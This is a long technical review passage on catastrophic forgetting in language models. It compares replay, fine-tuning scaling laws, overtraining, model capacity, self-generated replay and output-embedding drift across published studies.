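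Neither result is much evidence about whether pretraining is responsible. Scialom and colleagues trained one model from scratch on the task sequence, but it hardly learned the tasks. Luo and colleagues compared only pretrained models. So did *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* (Wu, Caccia and colleagues, 2022), which tested five of them with four continual learning methods on three benchmarks. The best matched comparison on text is still the DistilBERT experiment by Mehta and colleagues.

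### Eight new tasks with a little replay

Scialom and colleagues started from the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0, a version of the text model T5 that had trained on 50 datasets phrased as written instructions. The new tasks required the model to write simpler versions of sentences, headlines containing a given word, haiku, answers to questions about Covid-19, questions that a passage might answer, sympathetic replies, explanations of why two sentences agree or conflict, and tweets in the style of a celebrity. Each task had 100,000 training examples, with smaller datasets repeated to reach that number.

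They first varied the amount of replay while the model learned a single new task. They tested its older abilities on 12 datasets that T0 had never trained on but could already handle reasonably well, with tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Without replay, performance on these datasets collapsed. Replaying 0.25 per cent of each earlier training dataset kept it almost stable, and 1 per cent kept it flat. The amount of replay did not affect how well the model learned the new task.

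With 1 per cent replay, the models then learned all eight tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the 12 datasets fell from 48.2 to 46.6 per cent in the smaller model and from 65.6 to 64.4 per cent in the larger one, although the replay included no examples from those datasets. Final scores on the new tasks were very close to what Scialom and colleagues call the upper bound, the best score the model reaches when fine-tuned on that task. Across all the tests, the smaller model kept 98.0 per cent of its upper bounds and the larger one 99.8 per cent. Reversing the order of the tasks gave similar results for the smaller model.

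These upper bounds equal each model's scores immediately after it learned each task in the sequence. The percentages therefore measure forgetting, but not whether earlier training made later tasks harder to learn.

Although only 1 per cent of the examples for each earlier dataset were replayed, replay also made up more than a third of the training data by the eighth task. One per cent of 100,000 examples is 1,000, and T0 already had 50 training datasets to replay, so the eighth task's mixture would contain about 57,000 old examples alongside 100,000 new ones. The Covid-19 dataset had only about 2,000 distinct questions before repetition, so 1,000 replayed examples could cover up to half of them.

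The quality of the replayed data mattered too. Scialom and colleagues tested LAMOL, a method in which the model generates imitations of earlier examples and replays those. Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter T0, LAMOL ended with 33.6 per cent on the 12 datasets, compared with 46.6 per cent when real examples were replayed.

### The test with random weights

To find out why the models retained so much, Scialom and colleagues repeated the sequence from three other starting points. These were a 3-billion-parameter T5 with ordinary pretraining but no instruction tuning, the same architecture with random weights, and T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters. The table shows the upper bound on five tasks, followed by the score at the end of the sequence. Scales differ between tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

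| Starting model | Headlines with the required word | Haiku | Covid-19 questions | Sympathetic replies | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 3B | 0.1 → 0.0 | 9.6 → 9.6 | 25.2 → 25.2 | 36.3 → 28.1 | 33.1 → 30.7 |
| T5-small | 67.8 → 64.8 | 53.4 → 51.8 | 54.1 → 49.5 | 51.3 → 51.2 | 33.8 → 32.3 |
| T5, 3B | 89.4 → 88.3 | 63.0 → 62.3 | 89.9 → 85.8 | 55.3 → 55.5 | 71.6 → 73.1 |
| T0, 3B | 81.0 → 77.5 | 62.6 → 60.4 | 90.0 → 86.8 | 55.7 → 55.3 | 71.8 → 72.4 |

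T5 did about as well as T0, so retaining the new tasks didn't depend on instruction tuning. T5-small learned several tasks less well but still kept most of what it learned, so retention didn't depend on large size either. Scialom and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn continually comes from pretraining.

The comparison with random weights doesn't establish this, because the model that started from random weights had little to forget, like Model C in the earlier invented example. It put the required word in its headlines 0.1 per cent of the time, and it scored lower on haiku and on Covid-19 questions than T0 did before T0 had trained on either task. Its largest loss was on sympathetic replies, where its score fell from an already poor 36.3 to 28.1.

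The result shows that a 3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch can't learn to write from 100,000 examples per task under the settings that suited T0. A fair test of forgetting would need a from-scratch model that learns the tasks first, which would take either a much smaller model or far more data. All the models used replay, so the experiment can't show how well pretraining alone protects performance on earlier tasks. Without replay, the pretrained models in the fifteen-task benchmark of Mehta and colleagues lost around 20 points.

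### Five tasks without replay

Luo and colleagues studied the loss of general abilities, mainly in four sizes of BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned multilingual model, from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. They trained each model to simplify sentences and then to write sympathetic replies, questions, explanations and headlines, in that order, with 100,000 examples per task and three passes over the data. After each task, they tested the model on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

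Their forgetting score is the average relative drop from the model's performance before the sequence:

$$FG = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score on a benchmark before the first task, $R_m$ is the score after task $m$, and $N$ is the number of tasks. The result is averaged over the benchmarks of each type. The scores for MMLU (the knowledge benchmark) and RACE (the reading benchmark) were as follows.

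| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge, before → end (%) | Forgetting score | Reading, before → end (%) | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0 |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3 |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6 |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that forgetting becomes more severe as models grow from 1 to 7 billion parameters. But each question in these two benchmarks has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent, and all four models ended at about that level on knowledge. The largest model's score fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues point out.

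One can correct for guessing with a formula from *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among $k$ options, and its accuracy is $a$, then the share of answers it knows is

$$a_{\text{known}} = \frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

The largest BLOOMZ's reading accuracy fell from 48.8 to 33.1 per cent, which corresponds to knowing 31.7 per cent of the answers at first and 10.7 per cent at the end, so it kept about 34 per cent of what it knew. The smallest went from knowing 15.7 per cent of the answers to 3.0 per cent and kept about 19 per cent, and the two middle sizes kept 29 and 27 per cent. On this measure the largest model retained the greatest share of its reading ability, and on knowledge every model lost nearly everything. All four sizes therefore forgot severely, but these results are poor evidence that larger models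 are more vulnerable.

The evidence on prior instruction tuning is also mixed. LLaMA-7B, which had none, fell from 37.3 to 24.1 per cent on knowledge benchmarks. Alpaca, the same model after training on 52,000 general instructions, fell from 39.3 to 29.9 per cent, and it also forgot much less on reasoning and reading. BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, had a higher forgetting score than BLOOM on all three types of benchmark, though it still finished slightly ahead on each. Luo and colleagues attribute BLOOMZ's greater forgetting to its higher starting scores.

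### Replay, training length and what each study measured

The two studies share tasks and the number of examples per task, but differ in most other respects.

| | Scialom and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | T0, 3 and 11 billion parameters | BLOOMZ, 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters |
| New tasks | 8 | 5 of the same 8 |
| Replay | 1% of each earlier dataset | None in the main experiment |
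| Training | Over 1,000 steps for the whole sequence | About 9,400 steps per task for the larger models |
| Abilities tested at the end | The new tasks, T0's 50 training datasets and 12 unseen ones | General benchmarks |
| Forgetting measure | Final score divided by upper bound | Average relative drop from the starting score |
| From-scratch model | Yes, but it barely learned | No |

Part of the conflict disappears when forgetting earlier tasks is separated from forgetting what was learned in pretraining. Most of the scores that Scialom and colleagues report are for the eight tasks in the sequence. Luo and colleagues study only the loss of abilities the models had beforehand. They report scores on the instruction tasks before training and right after it, which doesn't show whether BLOOMZ could still simplify sentences after learning to write headlines.

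But that distinction can't explain everything, because Scialom and colleagues also tested 12 datasets that T0 could handle before the sequence began. T0 kept those abilities too, whereas BLOOMZ lost its comparable ones.

Replay explains this better, and an experiment in each study supports that explanation. When Scialom and colleagues removed replay, T0 lost its abilities on the 12 datasets, much as BLOOMZ did. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of the knowledge benchmark fell from 34.7 per cent to 26.8 after training on the task data alone, but only to 30 when Luo and colleagues mixed in 10,000 general instructions. The instructions therefore prevented about 40 per cent of the loss. They may have helped less than replay helped T0 because they didn't come from LLaMA's own earlier training.

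Training length may also contribute. Luo and colleagues trained the larger models in batches of 32, which means about 47,000 steps for the whole sequence, compared with a little over 1,000 for T0. But the difference in training was smaller than the step counts suggest, because T0 used much larger batches and its 3-billion-parameter version used a learning rate of 0.001, fifty times that of BLOOMZ. Neither study varied training length while holding everything else fixed. T0 also collapsed after training on a single task without replay, which suggests that a short run is enough to cause severe forgetting.

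### How forgetting grows with fine-tuning

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA on either instructions or recent news articles. He varied the amount of training, up to 260 steps, and the number of trainable weights, which he changed by setting the LoRA rank between 8 and 256.

To measure forgetting, he recorded which word the original model predicted next at each point in text from Wikipedia. The forgetting loss is the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy on those predictions, so it rises as the fine-tuned model gives them less probability. It measures how far the model has departed from its earlier behaviour, including where that behaviour was wrong.

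Across all the runs, the forgetting loss was close to a straight-line function of the loss on the new data:

$$L_{\text{forget}} \approx -c\,L_{\text{new}} + s$$

The slope $c$ was about 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news. On the instructions, lowering the new-task loss by 0.1 therefore raised the forgetting loss by about 0.17, largely regardless of how many weights were trainable. The line explained about 95 per cent of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97 per cent for the news. Kalajdzievski also fitted the new-task loss with a formula borrowed from work on pretraining:

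$$L_{\text{new}}(P,N) = c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} + s'$$

$P$ is the number of trainable weights, $N$ is the number of steps, and the other letters are fitted constants. Increasing $P$ or $N$ shrinks the bracketed term and lowers the loss on the new data. Forgetting follows the same curve with the opposite sign, so it rises with both.

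If this relationship holds generally, early stopping and LoRA with a low rank reduce forgetting only by reducing learning. That is a reason to compare models at equal performance on the new task, as Ramasesh and colleagues did with their frontiers. Kalajdzievski also infers that larger models forget more mainly because they learn the new task better, but he didn't test this, since every run began from the same model. The results of Luo and colleagues give this inference little support, because the BLOOMZ models with 3 and 7.1 billion parameters scored almost the same on three of the five tasks, while their forgetting scores on knowledge were 14.6 and 18.4.

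The law is also based on only one model, two datasets and one fine-tuning method. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) instead studies fine-tuning all the weights, citing evidence that methods like LoRA usually fit the new data less well.

Fine-tuning can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. After 200 training steps on the instructions, Llama's score on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2 per cent of them. The share of changed answers overstates the loss of knowledge, because it includes switches from one wrong answer to another. Changes in safety behaviour were easier to interpret. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the version trained on news refused 24, and the version trained on instructions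 refused 16.

### Continuing pretraining instead of fine-tuning

A language model can also continue pretraining on new text, without labelled tasks. In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to predict masked words for five more rounds, each on 20,000 scientific abstracts from two new fields. They used no method to reduce forgetting. After each round, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on a task unrelated to science, such as detecting emotion in tweets, and compared it with a copy of the original model fine-tuned on the same task.

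They ran a similar experiment on images, with five rounds of training on photos of plants and animals and a control task of recognising household objects. Two models, a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), kept training on labelled classification, as in their original pretraining. A third, BEiT, kept training to predict hidden patches of images, which needs no labels.

| Model | Continued training | Control task | Accuracy from original weights (%) | Accuracy after five rounds (%) |
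|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Self-supervised | Emotion in tweets | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| BERT | Self-supervised | Emotion in tweets | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| BEiT | Self-supervised | Objects | 90.2 | 86.5 |
| ViT | Labelled classes | Objects | 90.6 | 77.4 |
| ResNet101 | Labelled classes | Objects | 94.7 | 74.4 |

The self-supervised models lost far less. A separate test, which trained only a new classifier on the image models' frozen features, showed the same contrast. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 22.0 per cent and the ViT's from 91.9 to 48.3, while BEiT's stayed near 52.5. But BEiT's features were much weaker from the start, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

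This is consistent with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that both supervised and self-supervised pretraining reduce forgetting. They varied the pretraining. Cossu and colleagues changed the kind of pretraining and the kind of later training together, so their result may mostly reflect how labelled training after pretraining changes the features.

The text models had small losses. On ten further language tasks, using the models' features without fine-tuning, the average score fell by about 2.5 points for RoBERTa and 2.7 for BERT. BERT did worse on all ten. Cossu and colleagues say these results show no clear signs of forgetting, which seems a little generous.

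Cossu and colleagues' main test is also lenient, because each model trains on the control task before its accuracy is measured. The test shows whether a model can relearn a task as well as before, whereas Scialom, Luo and their colleagues tested models without retraining them. Self-supervised pretraining did not protect RoBERTa in a class-incremental test, where Cossu and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify abstracts from two new fields at a time. It finished at 20.0 per cent accuracy, which means it could classify only the last pair. Replaying 500 stored abstracts raised this to 52.9 per cent, and a classifier on frozen features reached 69.2 per cent, against about 80 per cent for joint training.

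The study includes a from-scratch RoBERTa, but it was trained on all ten fields at once, so it had no earlier task to forget. It reached 80.5 per cent, against 82.3 for the model pretrained on Wikipedia. Since the from-scratch model learned the task nearly as well, training both on the fields one after another would have been a much better test than using the randomly initialized 3-billion-parameter model.

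Results are similar when larger models continue pretraining. According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) found that most models kept improving as they trained on successive domains, and only Llama 2 models got worse. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes work by Fujii and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues in which models adapted to a new language outperformed models trained from scratch. The researchers mixed text in the new language with earlier pretraining data, which is again replay. Their comparisons concern how well the models learned the new language, so they don't show that from-scratch models would forget more.

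### Counting answers lost and gained

In practice, developers usually fine-tune a model on broad mixtures of data, often in one or two stages, instead of on sequences like those above. They check that the model keeps its general abilities. The 2025 *Mapping* study, from a team in Tübingen, measured forgetting in almost 30 such cases, using public models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

Instead of comparing average accuracy, the team checked each question before and after training. Forgetting is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right. Both include lucky guesses, so the team subtracted the number of changes that guessing alone would produce. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the correction for forgetting is

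$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The correction multiplies the share of questions the model got right by luck before training by the share it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but loses 15 answers and gains 15 others. Average accuracy shows no forgetting. The correction is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5 questions, and subtracting it from each count leaves roughly 10 lost and 10 gained.

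The table gives selected results in percentage points and the share of answers each model got right beforehand, with the same kind of correction applied.

| Training | Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
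| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Further pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ, 32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron, 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
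| Reasoning, large maths dataset | OpenMath2, 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen had lost about 9 per cent of its prior knowledge and the 3-billion-parameter one about 17 per cent. Luo and colleagues report the opposite trend, but their reading scores agree with the Qwen results after correction for guessing.

The training data seem to matter more than the training method. QwQ, which was trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers, lost 5.4 points. A model of the same size, trained from the same base to imitate another model's reasoning, lost 6.0. The heavy losses came from training on narrow datasets of maths or code. OpenThinker3, which trained on a broader mixture, lost 8.4 points at 7 billion parameters, less than half as much as the code model of the same size. Some published models lost far more than others with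 similar training, and the team found no single factor to explain the differences.

The team argues that continual learning research overstates how much models forget in realistic training. That seems right for instruction tuning, but there is probably a selection effect, since a company is unlikely to release a model that has visibly lost its general knowledge. The models also went through few stages of training, so we can't tell from these results how much they would forget over a long sequence of narrow tasks.

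The counts are also noisy because the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so an answer could change from right to wrong without any training. INTELLECT-2, which the team suspects had hardly changed from its starting point, lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4, which gives a rough idea of the noise in a strong 32-billion-parameter model. Weaker models, which are less sure of their answers, may vary more. Some categories are narrow too. The largest losses after instruction tuning were often in "culture", which has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

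A model can get an old task wrong without having lost the knowledge it needs. The code models sometimes put their answer inside a Python program or gave a number where the test required a letter, and these answers were marked wrong. The models trained further on code also appeared to forget much more when prompted without worked examples than with them. The same may be true of narrow fine-tuning. The *Mapping* study cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which fine-tuning mainly changed the model's inference about which task to perform. A model that has just trained on headlines might answer an old question with a headline while still holding the information needed to answer it, and a few replayed examples could be enough to restore the old behaviour.

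## Language models pretrained close to the limit of their capacity

Ramasesh and colleagues found no case in which longer pretraining made an image classifier forget more. Language models that are small for the amount of text they have seen behave differently. Past some point, further pretraining still improves them, but fine-tuning then damages them so much that they end up worse than copies with less pretraining. Almost all of this evidence concerns forgetting what was learned in pretraining, and hardly any of it includes a from-scratch model. It can therefore show how much pretraining is too much for a model of a given size, but not whether pretrained models forget earlier tasks less than from-scratch ones.

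### Overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers published copies from many points in its pretraining, and the team fine-tuned these on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, using the learning rate that worked best for instruction following. They then tested each copy on instruction following and ten general benchmarks.

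Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving as it trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on school science questions. It did about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining brought no lasting benefit. The team calls this effect catastrophic overtraining, and it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens.

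The effect wasn't universal. When OLMo-1B learned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, although it also increased the losses on older benchmarks. Under the same conditions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

The public copies all came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so a copy trained on more tokens also had a lower final learning rate. To remove this confound, the team pretrained its own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. When the team added random noise of a given size to the weights, the loss on web text rose more in models that had trained for longer, an effect the team calls progressive sensitivity. The loss also rose more in these models after fine-tuning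 at a fixed learning rate.

Choosing the best learning rate for each model didn't always help. Even with the rate that gave the best result on the new task, 30-million-parameter models pretrained beyond some point got worse at predicting web text after learning four of the six new tasks, and worse at two of the new tasks themselves. A lower rate could delay the damage, but the model then learned the new task less well.

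### Why longer training could make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a simplified two-layer linear network. During pretraining it learns one feature at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of feature $n$, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise added to each weight afterwards. Learning feature $n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but noise acting through the new feature adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The loss after noise therefore changes by at least

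$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With a width of 100 and a variance of 0.001, $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.2. A feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and raises it by 0.10, so it's worth learning. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises it by 0.02, so the noisy network would do better without it. Because the network learns weaker features as training goes on, it eventually starts learning ones that raise the loss more than they lower it. In this account, that happens even though the network is large enough to represent the whole pretraining task.

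Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the forgetting to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends not to settle where the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss is above about $2/\eta$, so lowering the rate allows the model to enter sharper regions, as may have happened in OLMo-2 7B. Two of the models they studied, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), were pretrained at a constant learning rate until a final phase in which it fell. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining, forgetting also jumped at the point where the rate began to fall.

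Token count alone can't easily explain that jump, because the model had trained on a great deal of text at the constant rate without becoming more fragile. The evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Lower learning rates may not be the whole cause, since Springer's small models all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the effects of token count and learning rate are hard to separate. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, which reports the flat-minimum experiments at Carnegie Mellon, also found that standard models became more fragile with more text and that sharpness-aware pretraining delayed this. Those results fit both explanations.

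### Bits and tokens per parameter

*Forgetting in Language Models*, from a team at New York University, offers a third explanation, that a small model runs out of storage capacity. Earlier research estimated that a transformer language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. The team compares this capacity with the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. Developers who want the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute use about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. Those who want a small model that takes little compute to run train it on many more, up to 60,000 per parameter.

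A model with 6 million parameters can store roughly 12 to 24 million bits. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 120 million tokens and have 0.1 to 0.2 bits of storage for each. The team trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, which leaves between 0.0001 and 0.0003 bits per token. The model can keep only the most useful patterns in that text, and it may have to lose some of them to learn something new.

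The team then fine-tuned two models on Spanish, one pretrained at 20 tokens per parameter and the other at 17,000, while penalising changes to their predictions on earlier text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one improved only by losing some of its English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the lightly trained model had learned less English to begin with.

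A second experiment used models of different sizes, all pretrained to the same loss. Each model then trained on Spanish toward a fixed target, and the larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models couldn't reach the target in 100 passes over the data.

Comparing models at equal loss doesn't isolate the effect of size, however, because a larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text. The larger models therefore also had fewer tokens per parameter. The result fits the capacity explanation, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would still forget less at the same number of tokens per parameter.

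### Replaying the model's own text

The same study found a much stronger remedy than size. Before fine-tuning, the team froze a copy of the model and had it generate text, starting only from the marker that opens a document. This text resembles the pretraining data, so the original data isn't needed. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the replay. $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the generated text, which measures how far the current model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the frozen copy. If the copy gives one word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the current model gives both 0.5, the penalty is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. If the model's predictions haven't changed, the penalty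 is zero.

A 2-million-parameter model was trained from scratch on four tasks in turn: adding, reversing and sorting digits, then addition modulo 1,000. It completely lost its earlier abilities without replay, but forgot nothing when it replayed its own samples. This small test is the only one in the study with a sequence of several tasks, and it shows that a model can keep its earlier tasks without general pretraining if it can replay them.

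In a larger test, a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens learned from 10 million tokens of maths text. Replay with the KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, and replaying the model's own samples worked as well as replaying real pretraining data. Across a range of model sizes and amounts of pretraining, replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did, although larger models still forgot less at equal pretraining loss. Replay also allowed fine-tuning at a high learning rate, which takes much less time but normally increases forgetting.

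Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a published model, also kept nearly all of its general knowledge while learning Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Its original pretraining data wasn't public, so the team also tried replaying another model's data. The KL penalty worked about equally well on this data, but ordinary next-token training on it caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning, probably because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as well as the Verilog.

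These results are more favourable to generated replay than the T0 experiments, where imitated examples preserved much less than real ones. However, the heavily overtrained 6-million-parameter model could still improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English when it replayed its own text. Most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and only one new task.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested whether replay reduces the harm from overtraining, using copies of OLMo-1B with different amounts of pretraining. Mixing a constant share of pretraining examples into instruction tuning reduced the harm, and so did moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. An overtrained model's fragility therefore depends partly on how abruptly its training data change.

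In the 205-million-parameter test, LoRA learned less maths than full fine-tuning and forgot more. But the team used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. *A Deafening Silence* tuned the rate for each method when a 500-million-parameter Qwen model learned Korean. LoRA's best rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. At that rate, it forgot 12 per cent less but also learned 27 per cent less, so any protection was small compared with the loss of learning.

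### Rare tasks and early data

Size can also help a model retain information during pretraining. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on general text and mixed in new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks.

They explain this with a simplified network with room for a fixed number of features. After long training, it keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing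 about the rare task, however long it trains. With room for five, it also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

In a related experiment, the rare task appeared only once every 1,280 steps. Small networks began to learn it each time, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger networks kept more of it between appearances and built on it. They had already fitted the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak gradients and overwrote less. The networks started from random weights, so the experiment is more evidence that size can reduce forgetting without pretraining.

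Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which early data make later data harder to learn. They compared two copies of a network with $N$ parameters. One trained first on the target data and the other on different data, and both then went through the same long second phase, mostly on the target. Primacy sensitivity is the gap in target loss that remains:

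$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\left[\ell\big(\theta_{\text{other first}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta_{\text{target first}}(t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the target data and $\theta(t)$ the weights after $t$ steps. If a network ends with 5 per cent error when trained on other data first and 2 per cent when trained on the target data first, its primacy sensitivity is 3 points. Primacy sensitivity measures loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

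The first experiments used small networks that classified images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, with randomly labeled images as the "different data". Narrow networks that began with random labels ended much less accurate on the real labels than those that did not, but this gap shrank almost to zero as width increased. By the end, networks of every size had forgotten most of the random labels. Early training can therefore keep hindering a network that has forgotten most of what it learned from it.

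Language models that spent the first half of training on code, maths, German or Finnish ended with higher loss on English than models that began with English. This effect did not fade across models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, with training data that grew with their size. Harwani and Zheng conclude that a larger model remains vulnerable to the effect if its training data also grow, because it still has too little capacity for its task.

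The training schedule makes it doubtful that these models were close to the limit of their capacity. The 100-million-parameter model saw about 2.9 bytes of text per parameter and the largest about 1.4, both less than one token. By the New York University team's measure, the models were far from full. The English-first models also saw more than twice as much English in total, because the second phase was only three quarters English. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was largely long enough for convergence, but with so little text, some of the gap probably reflects how much English the models saw and not just when they saw it.

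### Forgetting that capacity does not explain

A model can also forget in places where it isn't short of room. *A Deafening Silence* traced much of the forgetting in language models to the output embeddings of words that are rare or absent in the new data. An output embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to score one token as the possible next one. If $h$ is the model's internal summary of the text so far, $w_t$ the embedding of token $t$, and $p_t$ the probability the model gives it, the gradient of the loss is

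$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,h \;\text{ if } t \text{ is the correct next token, and } \;p_t\,h \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Training moves the correct token's embedding towards $h$ and every other embedding away from it. If a token never appears in the new data, its embedding only moves away. Each gradient is tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. Small gradients that always point the same way therefore produce nearly full-sized steps.

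Raising $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings alone stops most of this. If a weight's gradients have a typical size of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ leaves it about three quarters of a full step, while an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ leaves it 0.03 per cent of one. The team tested this change while models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters from four families learned Korean. In seven of eight cases it removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting, with little or no loss of learning on average. The exception was the smallest model, which forgot so severely at its best learning rate that the method worked only at lower rates.

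The team had also frozen different parts of the models to see which ones caused the forgetting. In five of the six models tested, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51 per cent without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the rest of the network reduced it by at most about 12 per cent. The models learned Korean just as well without changing these output weights, so they didn't need them for the new language, and a shortage of capacity can't explain why the weights changed.

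Forgetting also depended on vocabulary. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, tokens that were rare in the new data made up 34 per cent of the old text when the model trained on maths, 56 per cent when it trained on code and 63 per cent when it trained on Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 nats. When the new data were English instructions, with familiar words, changing $\epsilon$ removed only 6 to 15 per cent of the forgetting. Correcting the embeddings after training recovered less than 5 per cent, because the rest of the network had already adjusted to the drift.

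In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also separate changes in output from loss of knowledge. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating text that used the deleted rules, but for many times longer they could still interpret those rules in the text they were given and make correct predictions from them. The time until a model stopped generating text with a rule scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, and the time until its internal representation of the rule decayed scaled with the inverse square. A learning rate ten times lower should therefore delay the first change tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

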